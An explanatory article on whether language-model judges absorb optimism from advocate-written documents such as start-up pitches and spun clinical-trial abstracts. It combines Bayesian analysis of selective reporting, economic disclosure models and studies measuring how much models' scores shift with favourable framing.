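# Do Language Model Judges Absorb the Optimism of Advocate-Written Context?

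## What does it mean for a judge model to absorb an advocate's optimism?

A judge model is a language model asked to score, rank, estimate a probability or assess a risk. For example, an investor might give one a start-up's pitch and ask for the chance that the firm survives three years. The founders wrote the pitch and want the investor's money, so it is advocate-written context, meaning text whose author benefits from a favourable judgement. Suppose the model answers 70%, but answers 55% when given the same facts in flat prose. The extra 15 points came from how the founders wrote the pitch. Absorption is the part of such a shift that goes beyond what the text's evidence warrants, given who wrote it.

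Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists several forms the judge's output can take, including a score, a choice between two candidates, a ranking and a written critique. People use models as judges mainly because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). Much of the judging concerns other models' answers, but *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) also points to medical, legal and financial uses.

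Investment is a good setting for studying this problem because nearly everything an investor reads about a young firm comes from the firm. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *The Long View*, reports that investors use models to screen biotech companies before a founder gets a meeting. Tang and Carson (2026), who built a pitch-reading system for a UK early-stage fund, warn in *DealsFlow* that promotional language can inflate scores when a model assigns them directly. The prompt can be as simple as one baseline in *DIALECTIC* (2026), a multi-agent system for evaluating start-ups, which gives the model questions and answers about a company, tells it to assume the role of a venture capitalist, and asks for a yes or a no.

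### Why advocates' documents lean favourable

An advocate can write an overly optimistic document without lying. A founder who forecasts break-even in eighteen months, for example, may believe the forecast. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, and later writers extended it to costs, risks and benefits. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes it as planning unrealistically close to the best case. The planner works from the details of the current project and neglects how similar projects turned out.

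Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately distorting information to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg classes it as lying. He reports one engineer's explanation that cost estimates always came in low because, with the true figures, "nothing would be built". Much of the distortion works by omission. Promoters of a railway may leave safety requirements or geological risk out of the first estimate, then add them gradually once the project is hard to stop.

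The best-known numbers come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the estimate at the time of the decision to build with the final construction cost, in constant prices, for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs overran in 86% of the projects, and actual costs were on average 28% above the estimate. Rail had the largest average overrun, at 44.7%, and roads the smallest, at 20.4%. Random error would have produced overestimates about as often as underestimates, so it cannot explain this pattern, but either lying or sincere optimism could, since both push estimates down. Flyvbjerg and colleagues favour lying as the explanation but say that they have not finally proved it. After a long argument with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg came to believe that both causes operate, and that deliberate distortion becomes the main one as the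 stakes and the political pressure rise. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the estimate, because either cause makes it too low.

Researchers face a milder form of the same pressure. Positive results are easier to publish and do more for a career or a product, so researchers have a reason to describe a disappointing trial optimistically, a practice the medical literature calls spin.

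Choosing among proposals makes the effect of optimism worse. Flyvbjerg argues that a funder who picks the projects that look best on paper will tend to pick those with the largest underestimates of cost and overestimates of benefit, and that these go on to disappoint the most. The same would hold for a judge model that ranks a thousand pitches and forwards the top twenty. Some readers correct for optimism. During the Apollo programme, NASA's engineers first estimated a cost of $10 billion. The agency's leadership objected that this assumed everything would work, so the engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion. The leadership then gave Congress a figure of $20 billion. They jokingly called the difference the "administrator's discount".

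### Evidence, selective reporting and framing

A favourable text can raise an estimate through new evidence, selective reporting or framing, and most real documents mix them. Suppose a start-up's pitch tells an investor that 40 of its 50 pilot customers renewed their contracts. If the investor did not know this, it is new evidence, and the estimate ought to rise. Selective reporting means stating true facts that favour a conclusion and omitting those that do not, as the pitch would if it did not mention that the ten customers who left had brought in half the revenue. Framing is the way an author words or arranges the facts. For example, "80% of customers renewed" and "20% of customers left" describe the same pilot.

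Only new evidence fully justifies a rise in the judge's estimate. A selectively reported fact is true and counts for something, but a careful reader considers what an advocate would have left out and raises their estimate less. On the usual view, framing gives the reader no reason to change their estimate.

People's choices change with the wording even when the facts stay the same. In the classic experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that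 the certain option became 400 people dying, and only 22% chose it. When 36 research teams later repeated the experiment together, the effect held up but was distinctly smaller.

Such a reaction is not obviously a mistake, because two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that speakers do not choose their wording at random. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In one experiment they describe, participants reporting a research team's record to a manager were more likely to count successes rather than failures when the team was strong. A listener who hears "30 successes out of 50" can therefore infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

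This objection is strong for a neutral speaker, such as a doctor describing a treatment, but much weaker for a founder. Wording carries information only to the extent that the speaker would have chosen different words if the facts were worse, and a founder raising money will write "80% renewed" whether 80% is good or dreadful for the industry. The definition of absorption therefore has to mention who wrote the text, because the same shift can be reasonable when the author is neutral and count as absorption when the author is an advocate.

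Framing is also hard to separate from selective reporting. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment by Anton Kühberger in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option in the disease problem was described in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. At least some of the apparent effect of wording may therefore come from leaving out half of the description.

### Measuring absorption and built-in tilt

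Absorption is a difference between two contexts:

absorption = judgement(advocate version) − judgement(neutral version), with the facts held fixed

If the facts are the same and the wording adds no information about them, the warranted shift is zero and the entire observed shift is absorption. Absorption can be calculated without knowing how the firm turned out.

A judge model may also have a built-in tilt, a tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic even when the context is neutral. The most direct way to measure this tilt is to compare the model's estimates from neutral descriptions with what later happened. The table gives invented figures for three models that judge a group of firms, half of which survive.

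| | Estimate from neutral text | Estimate from the pitch | Built-in tilt | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | +20 | 0 |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 0 | +15 |
| Model C | 35% | 50% | −15 | +15 |

Model A's estimates for these firms are badly wrong, but the founders' prose doesn't cause the error, so rewriting the pitches would not help. Model C looks perfect when tested only on pitches, because its pessimistic bias and the optimism it absorbs from the pitches happen to cancel out. Its estimates would be too low if it were given a document by a less enthusiastic author.

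Outcomes take years to arrive, so Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure built-in tilt without them. They wrote 60 short scenarios with no stated odds and asked each model for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for that of the bad one. A consistent model's two answers add up to 100. Their score is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and they read a positive value as optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models they tested came out positive, between +4.2 and +16.6 points. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the base rate (how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases), the models simply repeated it and the skew vanished.

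Skew equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it counts the two answers equally and can miss which outcome a model favours. A model that answers 60 to both questions scores +20 although it favours neither outcome. A model that gives an even bet a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure scores zero, despite its optimism. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama say that Skew tests internal consistency, not accuracy, and they trace GPT-5.4-mini's high score to inflated estimates of both outcomes. Their results show that models' answers are inconsistent in a stable direction, but they are weaker evidence that most models are optimistic, because a habit of overestimating whatever event the question names would produce the same scores.

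Measuring a judge's accuracy requires known outcomes. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,000 anonymised founder profiles to test whether models can predict who succeeds. Success is rare. The market as a whole picks a winner 1.9% of the time, and the leading venture firms do 2.9 times better. If an advocate's optimism raised a model's estimate by even a few percentage points, that could outweigh everything else in the estimate. But *VCBench* can't measure how far a pitch would sway a model's forecasts, because its profiles follow a standard format and leave out the founders' own salesmanship.

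### Matched pairs and their main hazard

To measure absorption, an experimenter builds matched pairs, each made up of two versions of a document that are meant to differ only in framing. The same judge reads the two versions in separate calls, so that it cannot compare them and notice what the experimenter is testing.

The main hazard is that a rewrite often changes the information along with the tone. The change is obvious in another part of Cho and Koshiyama's study, where they added one sentence of favourable or unfavourable "narrative" to a scenario. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. They discuss the result as framing, but the added sentences included the information that a founder had ten years of industry experience, or had never run a start-up, which is evidence a good judge should respond to. The figures therefore don't show how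 much of either gap was absorption.

Other changes are easy to mistake for matters of style. An experimenter who tones down a pitch, for example, will probably turn "will reach profitability" into "may reach profitability". In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat adding or removing a hedge as a change of substance, because it alters how strongly the author commits to the claim. They argue that a valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the substance and keep it when an edit doesn't. They had seven judge models assess whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits ought to matter. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The judges were worse at detecting that a claim had become more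 emphatic than at detecting that it now covered more cases.

A small difference within a matched pair is therefore ambiguous too, because the judge may have discounted the framing or may hardly respond to anything.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) uses a more careful design, though it tests emotional appeals rather than optimism. In one scenario, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage but has a credit score of 672, below the required 680, so the right answer is to refuse. One version adds a story of hardship. Another adds an irrelevant passage, such as one about a botanical garden, that is within 10% of the story's length, in case longer prompts alone change the answer. A third has no story but raises the score to 700, which should change the refusal to an approval. Across the whole benchmark, the models passed 82.2% of these changed-evidence checks, so their decisions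 depended at least partly on the facts. Chun and Elkins concede that in real applications a story of hardship may itself be evidence about someone's finances, and they wrote theirs to have no bearing on the rule. This separation is harder for a start-up's pitch, which has no threshold to check against, and whoever rewrites it in neutral prose has to decide which of the founders' enthusiastic claims are facts.

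## How much should a judge discount a text written by an interested party?

Even when every fact in a pitch is true, the founders chose which facts to include, and the reader has to decide how much the selection is worth. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

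odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | good project) / P(text | bad project)

The likelihood ratio of a text is P(text | good project), the probability that the reader would see the text if the project were good, divided by P(text | bad project), the same probability if the project were bad. A favourable text should raise the estimate only to the extent that people with good projects are more likely to write it than people with bad ones. If every founder calls their market "enormous", the word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds should not change.

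### Three positive results out of ten

Suppose 20% of the start-ups that approach an investor succeed, so the odds that a firm will succeed are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 before the investor reads its pitch. Each firm has run the same ten checks, such as whether customers renew or whether the prototype passes a safety test. Each check comes out positive with probability 0.7 at a good firm (one that will succeed) and 0.4 at a bad one, independently of the others. One firm's founders report three positive results in their pitch, all true, and leave out the other seven results.

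A trusting reader treats the three results as a random sample of the ten. Each positive multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so three multiply them by 1.75³ = 5.36. The odds rise to 1.34, a probability of about 57%.

A wary reader knows that the founders looked through all ten results and picked three positive ones. Founders can do that whenever at least three of the ten are positive, so the likelihood ratio is

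P(at least 3 of 10 positive | good) / P(at least 3 of 10 positive | bad) = 0.998 / 0.833 = 1.20

The odds rise only to 0.30, a probability of about 23%. Among 1,000 firms, nearly all of the 200 good ones could have written this pitch, but so could 666 of the 800 bad ones.

The pitch should raise the estimate by 3 percentage points, but the trusting reader raises it by 37. The other 34 points are absorption. An experiment with matched pairs would miss this error, because the enthusiastic and neutral versions would contain the same three results. A trusting reader who ignored tone would answer 57% to both.

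The more results the founders had to choose from, the more a judge should discount the ones they present. If they picked three positives from five results, an estimate of 40% would be justified. If they picked three from twenty, the justified estimate would be almost exactly 20%, because nearly any firm could find three positives among that many.

Readers rarely know how an author chose what to report. Suppose a reader thinks the founders are equally likely to have picked three positive checks or reported three checks at random. The reader should then estimate 27%, much closer to the wary reader's 23% than to the trusting reader's 57%. Three positives are themselves evidence of picking, because founders who pick can nearly always show them, while three random checks all come out positive at only 34% of good firms and 6% of bad ones. Even a reader who was 90% sure that the founders reported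 at random should estimate no more than 42%.

The trusting reader's calculation also requires the checks to be independent. If the three results came from a single customer survey and always agreed, they would count as one result, and the estimate should reach only 30%.

Writers on the rationalist forum LessWrong call such material "filtered evidence". In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone who flips a possibly biased coin ten times and then announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Learning that a speaker with a particular method of choosing reported three heads is different from learning the result of three flips.

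The start-up example shows how much the method matters. The table gives the probability of success after reading, starting from 20%, for three ways the founders might have chosen what to report.

| Positive results in the pitch | A random sample of the checks | Picked from ten, and others may be positive too | Every positive result the founders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 80% | 39% | 11% |
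| 7 | 93% | 75% | 61% |
| 8 | 96% | 89% | 85% |

In the last column, the reader can infer that all the unreported checks came out negative. A bad firm gets four positives on average and a good one seven, so a complete list of three positives, or even five, should lower the estimate below the base rate. The founders would need at least six to raise it above that rate.

A reader's estimate can also rise and then fall during a single pitch. Replying to a commenter on his essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that belief should rise with each point a clever arguer makes and fall sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more points. If the founders announced their positive results one at a time, the reader's estimate would reach 75% after the seventh and drop to 61% once the reader learned there was no eighth.

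### When silence counts as bad news

The 1% in the table comes from treating every missing result as a failure. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Milgrom (1981) showed that a rational buyer should do this under certain conditions. He modelled a salesman who earns more commission the more a customer buys. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them.

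In the example of the ten checks, the argument starts with the strongest firms. Founders with ten positive results will publish all of them, so an investor who sees an incomplete list can conclude that the firm has nine positives at most. Founders with exactly nine don't want the investor to confuse them with weaker firms, so they publish all nine and admit the one failure. The same reasoning applies to founders with eight, and so on down, until concealment no longer helps anyone. Economists call this unravelling.

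Milgrom's proof is shorter. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if the seller had disclosed everything.

The result depends on strong assumptions, and a start-up's pitch breaks most of them. The buyer has to be able to verify both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption that Milgrom calls extreme. An investor often can't tell whether founders ran ten checks or three, so founders with bad results can stay silent and look like founders who have no results. If the investor thinks it equally likely that the founders ran only three checks and that they ran ten and listed every positive, three reported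 positives justify an estimate of 24%, compared with 1% under full unravelling.

Communication must also be free and unlimited. A founder may withhold a good figure because a competitor could use it, and in that case an investor can infer little about the firm from the omission. Limited space is a more common constraint. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An investor reading a pitch with room for only three results is in much the same position as that buyer. Leaving out a fourth positive result is normal in such a pitch, so the investor shouldn't treat it as an admission of failure.

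Unravelling also requires a sceptical reader, because founders have no reason to publish a failure if investors don't hold silence against them. Human readers often aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender could disclose private information or say nothing. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Founders have the same reason to leave out bad results if they learn that an investor's judge model doesn't treat silence as a bad sign.

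Milgrom (2008) returned to the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, with the example of a firm's officers who show investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by the firm's investment bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Unravelling applies best to items like the audited statement, because investors know that every such firm has accounts and would notice if they were missing. It applies less well to the demonstration, because nobody outside the firm knows how many earlier ones failed.

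### Working backwards from the speaker's motives

Much of a pitch is recommendation that the reader cannot check, such as the claim that this is the best investment in its sector. The weight of such a claim depends on why the author makes it. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) describes how a rational listener should respond. The listener works out what the speaker would have said if the recommended option were good and if it were bad, then uses what the speaker did say to infer which is more likely.

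The model starts with what the speaker wants. For any action *a* that the listener might take, such as investing, the speaker values

R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

Here R_L(a) is the listener's reward from action a, and R_S(a) is the speaker's reward if the listener takes that action. The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely self-interested) to 1 (cares only about the listener).

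The speaker then chooses what to say. The probability of choosing an utterance *u* is

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp{ β_S · Σ_a R_joint(a) · π_L(a | u) }

A is the set of actions open to the listener, and the sum runs over all of them. π_L(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes the words literally, would choose action *a* after hearing *u*. β_S measures how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance, and ∝ means "proportional to". Under this formula, the speaker favours utterances that would lead a naive listener to do what the speaker wants.

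Finally, the vigilant listener applies Bayes' rule:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) · P(R_S) · P(R_L) · P(λ)

The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's reward or benevolence sums over the possible values.

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the equations. An adviser can recommend a project or say nothing, and a naive listener invests only after a recommendation. Investing is worth +1 to the listener if the project is good and −1 if it is bad. The adviser is fairly selfish, with λ = 0.25, and β_S is 4. If the adviser earns no commission, the second equation gives a 73% chance of recommending a good project and a 27% chance of recommending a bad one. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, which raises the listener's probability that the project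 is good from 20% to 40%. With a commission worth 1 to the adviser, the chances of a recommendation become 98% and 88%. The ratio falls to 1.1, and the listener's probability should rise only to 22%. The commission "explains away" the recommendation, because the adviser would probably have made it even if the project were bad.

When λ is 0 and the two parties' rewards are unrelated, the adviser recommends good and bad projects equally often, so the recommendation carries no information. In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, the listener likewise discounted a purely self-interested speaker's testimony entirely.

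People's judgements broadly follow the model. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 participants judged recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card setting, the recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the bonus reduced trust less when they considered the recommender benevolent. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was at least 0.94 in all three settings.

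A cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, fitted the individual ratings about as well. A second experiment, with 555 participants, tested the two explanations against each other by having the speaker and listener share the pay-offs. For example, the credit card bonus was split equally between the person recommending the card and the person taking it. Larger bonuses then increased trust, as the rational model predicts, whereas the subtraction rule predicts that they would reduce it. A judge should therefore not discount in proportion to the author's stake alone. An adviser who invests their own money on the same terms as the investor has a large stake, but that stake gives them a reason to recommend good projects over bad ones.

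*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these three equations as the standard for language models. Several models came close to that standard in short vignettes, but not on real sponsored adverts.

Applied to a pitch, the model implies a heavy discount on the recommendation but offers less guidance on the facts. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *The Bottom Line*, where the owners of two boxes bid to hire a clever arguer, who will argue that the winner's box contains a diamond. The arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. But if boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and the arguer truthfully points out that this box has one, the stamp is still evidence of a diamond. An investor can likewise give no weight to a founder's "we will dominate this market" and still count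 the three positive checks, discounted as the wary reader would discount them.

### The cost of ignoring advocates

A judge can discount an interested party's text too much. Suppose the founders had reported eight positive results, picked from the same ten checks. Among 1,000 firms, 77 good ones and only 10 bad ones could do that, so the estimate should rise from 20% to 89%, even though the founders picked the results and want the investor's money. An advocate can easily find a few favourable facts about a bad project, but rarely eight out of ten. A reader who ignored all pitches would leave these 87 firms at 20%.

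Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. Filtering matters because the reader has to guess what the advocate left out. Someone who already knows the other side's best evidence has much less to guess, and should give the advocate's facts close to their full weight. An investor who has independently obtained the results of all ten checks doesn't need to discount the three in the pitch or count them a second time.

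Psychologists call the ability to strike this balance epistemic vigilance, a concept Dan Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the capacity to evaluate both the source of a message and its content. Evaluating the source means asking whether the speaker is competent and well-intentioned. Motivational vigilance is the part concerned with intentions and incentives. Basta and colleagues stress that vigilance is not distrust, since a vigilant listener accepts claims that survive scrutiny.

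To measure the difference, they borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They test whether a model gives way to users who disagree with it, but the same quantities apply to a judge that accepts or rejects pitches. If H is the share of good projects it accepts and F the share of bad ones, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

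where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells good from bad, and bias measures how reluctant it is to accept anything. Suppose a judge model accepts 80% of good projects and 60% of bad ones. After an instruction to be suspicious, it accepts 50% and 28%. It now lets through fewer than half as many bad projects, which looks like an improvement, but its sensitivity is about 0.6 in both cases. The instruction has made it stricter without making it any better at telling the projects apart.

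Vigilance slows learning even when it works. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, simulated listeners learning from speakers who tell only selected truths. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, took longer but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them. People also err by trusting too little. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, note that participants in experiments often make too little use of helpful information from others.

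*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents gain from helpful advice and lose from malicious advice. Six models were given tasks such as choosing the best genuine deal among online listings that included a scam. Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Advice from a helpful adviser raised this to 91%, and advice from a malicious one lowered it by 41 percentage points. An agent that ignored all advice would avoid the large loss but give up the 20-point gain. On these averages, ignoring all advisers gives a higher success rate than listening to all of them only when more than about a third are malicious.

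## Do models rate the same work more highly when it is presented favourably?

The clearest evidence comes from clinical trials, because presentation cannot change a trial's main result. Before a randomised controlled trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, such as the time until a cancer grows again. If patients on the new treatment do no better on that outcome than chance could easily explain, the researchers have a disappointing, statistically non-significant result to publish.

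Many of them use spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample in which about 60% of the abstracts of such trials contained it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) puts the range at 47% to 71%, depending on the medical field. Spin often combines favourable wording with selective emphasis. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials for myeloma, a blood cancer, and identifies spin in 25. In 20 of those, the authors described unfavourable results optimistically, for example by calling a non-significant difference "encouraging". In 12, they drew attention to secondary outcomes that came out better. Eleven trials had more than one kind of spin.

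### The spin study

Yun and colleagues took their material from an experiment on people that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. Boutron's team had collected 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Every trial had at least 100 patients and no significant result on any primary outcome, and every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. The team rewrote each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. They also replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "treatment A", so that readers could not rely on what they already knew.

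Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models and asked five questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10: whether the treatment would benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, whether the reader would like to see the full article, and whether another trial would be interesting. Boutron's participants, who were clinicians and cancer researchers, had answered the same questions. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reports that there were 300 participants.

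The models rated the benefit to patients 3.38 points higher on average when they read the spun version. That gap was almost five times the experts' gap of 0.71 points, and all 22 models had a larger gap than the experts. The experts wanted to read the full article more when the abstract was spun (by 0.77 points), but they rated the same trial as less rigorous (by 0.59) and less important (by 0.38), which suggests some vigilance. Perhaps an overstated conclusion lowered their opinion of the people who had written it. The models mostly did not lower their ratings of rigour or importance in response to spin.

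Yun and colleagues also asked each model directly whether an abstract contained spin. Half did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The models averaged 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. Extra training on medical text didn't help, since biomedical models averaged 0.63 and general open-weight models averaged 0.64. Outside oncology, *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports 95.8% accuracy for a language model tested on 60 psychiatric abstracts.

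The six models that detected spin with accuracy above 0.80 were still generally more susceptible to it than the experts. A model could correctly say that spin was present and then, in a separate call that didn't mention spin, give the treatment a high score.

Spin also carried over into summaries. Each model rewrote the abstracts in language that a fifth-grader could follow, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments scored higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The choice of rater affected the gap much more than the choice of summariser. In one pair of summaries, about a treatment given after surgery or radiosurgery for brain tumours, both mention that patients did not live longer with the treatment. But the summary of the spun abstract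 ends with the lower risk of the tumours returning, while the other ends with the conclusion that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes. No people rated the summaries, so it is unclear how much they would mislead a lay reader.

### What else differed between the versions

The 3.38 points don't measure framing alone, because Boutron's team changed more than the wording. Yun and colleagues print an example pair from a trial comparing two drugs for advanced breast cancer. Both versions contain the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 for the time until the disease progressed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio below 1 favours treatment A, but the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. Treatment A was "as effective as" the comparator in the original version and "not more effective" in the rewritten one.

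The rewriters also dropped two comparisons that favoured treatment A: the share of patients who had a clinical benefit (42.2% against 36.1%) and the median length of response among patients who responded (19.0 months against 10.8), although they kept a ratio showing that responses lasted longer with treatment A. They added the death rates, which were slightly worse for treatment A (35.4% against 33.5%), and a non-significant result for time to treatment failure. The neutral version therefore contained different evidence, so even a judge that ignored tone could reasonably give a somewhat lower score.

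In another pair, the two versions give results for different groups of patients. The trial tested whether adding a second procedure to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would detect more disease. The printed extract from the spun abstract gives a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% true positives against 11.4%). The extract from the neutral version gives the result for both groups combined (21.8% against 19.9%, not significant). GPT-4o Mini scored the benefit at 7 from the spun abstract and 3 from the neutral one. Some of that difference is a proper response to the combined result, which only the neutral version supplied, but some arose because the model did not allow for the possibility that the authors had picked their best subgroup, as a wary reader would have.

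The question about benefit is also ambiguous. A drug that works as well as an established one does benefit patients, so a low score for "not more effective than comparator B" may be too pessimistic. The gap between the two scores can't show which one was wrong.

Most of this criticism does not affect the comparison with the experts, who read the same pairs and had the same reasons to respond to the added and missing results. Their gap of 0.71 also reflects both wording and selection, but it was far smaller than the models' gap. The study is therefore good evidence that these models relied on the authors' presentation more than specialists did, but weaker evidence about how much of the 3.38 points counts as absorption.

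### Telling the model about the spin

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to shrink the gap. In the first two, they explained what spin is, advised more scepticism towards abstracts that contain it, and labelled each abstract as spun or not. The first used correct labels, and the average gap on treatment benefit fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points. The second used labels that each model had produced itself, and the gap fell only to 2.59. In the third, they gave the same explanation and advice but asked the model to decide whether the abstract was spun and then score it in the same answer. This reduced the gap to 1.14, still above the experts' 0.71.

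A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model read the evidence better. A model that took 1.44 points off every abstract labelled as spun, without looking at the evidence again, would produce the same improvement as the correct labels did. The effect could also be uneven, as it was in GPT-4o Mini's scores for the colposcopy trial. Correct labels lowered both scores by one point, from 7 and 3 to 6 and 2, which left the gap unchanged. The model's own labels widened the gap, with scores of 7 and 2. Detecting spin and scoring in one answer narrowed it, with scores of 4 and 2.

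The combined prompt also made two changes at once, advising scepticism and making the model look for spin before choosing a number. Yun and colleagues did not test the advice alone.

### Other specialties and newer models

Thirty cancer abstracts are a small sample, so Yun and colleagues built a second set from 150 abstracts in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Human reviewers had already identified these abstracts as spun, and this time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The average gap on treatment benefit was 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, while the models' own labels left it almost unchanged at 2.00. Detecting spin first also reduced the gap, but by less than it had on the cancer abstracts.

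The models' own labels failed because their average detection accuracy on this set was only 0.60. The set had equal numbers of spun and neutral abstracts, so a typical model flagged spun abstracts just 20 percentage points more often than neutral ones, and much of the extra scepticism went to neutral abstracts.

Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to using a model to write the neutral versions. GPT-4o may have left some spin in, or it may have changed fewer facts. Boutron's team added results that the original abstracts lacked, whereas GPT-4o was rewriting from the abstract and had no obvious source for missing results. If GPT-4o did change fewer facts, 1.99 is closer to the effect of wording alone. Both explanations are guesses, because the trials also came from different specialties and no experts rated the new pairs.

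All of these numbers are out of date, because the 22 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026). Windisch asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary endpoint (primary outcome). Given the title and abstract, the models were right 96% to 97% of the time. They recognised 96% to 98% of the 104 negative trials, some of which presumably had spun abstracts. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the main result, the models' answers matched the edited text in 96% to 99% of cases.

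These models can evidently find the main result and respond when it changes, so a gap in ratings can't be explained by a model reading the conclusion and skipping the numbers. Models could still absorb the optimism, because a judge can know that a trial missed its endpoint and still call the treatment promising. The text establishes whether the endpoint was met, but not how much the treatment would benefit patients.

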